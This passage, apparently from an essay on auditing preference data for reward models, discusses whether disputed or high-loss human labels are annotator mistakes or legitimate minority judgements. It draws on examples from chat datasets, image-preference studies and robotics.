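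The 34% estimate could be too high, because people who fail to notice a swapped choice may also be too easily persuaded by a confident explanation. It could also be too low, because the labellers saw every kind of disagreement with GPT-4, not only the extreme ones. Mistakes on clear-cut pairs have especially high losses, so they should be more common among the 500 lowest pairs than among contradicted labels in general. The data don't rule out a share of errors close to zero or as high as 84%, and the same is true of the share of minority preferences.

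The mix also depends on how much of the ranking the adversary covers. An adversary restricted to the worst few per cent of human labels would put its weight mostly on errors and minority votes. If it spread its weight over the worst 40%, it would also cover many near-ties, judging by the chance-level performance of the models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on the third and fourth tenths of HH. In other datasets it would also cover many correct but difficult pairs.

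### The choice of a standard

Auditors could narrow these ranges by asking the original annotators to relabel high-loss pairs without seeing their earlier answers, and by collecting votes from others. They would still have to decide which consistent answers count as wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can apply that reading consistently, giving the same labels when shown the same comparisons again. If the developer meant "informative", the second annotator's labels are errors by the developer's standard, even though they accurately record what that person values.

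Which labels count as errors in an audit depends on the referee, which may be a researcher, GPT-4, a reward model or the majority. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which studies preferences between generated images, acknowledges that minority labels include both mistakes and subjective judgements, and that "correct" is sometimes hard to define. Its method still favours whichever label better matches the general public's preferences, so it treats both kinds as something to correct.

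Robotics provides an extreme case of disagreement between human labels and a programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences between attempts at a robot-hand task contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, and describes the labels as exceptionally noisy. Random guessing would contradict the reward 50% of the time. Unless the excess is a sampling accident, the annotators were probably judging something the reward doesn't measure. Flipping all their labels would increase agreement with the reward but misrepresent what the annotators preferred.
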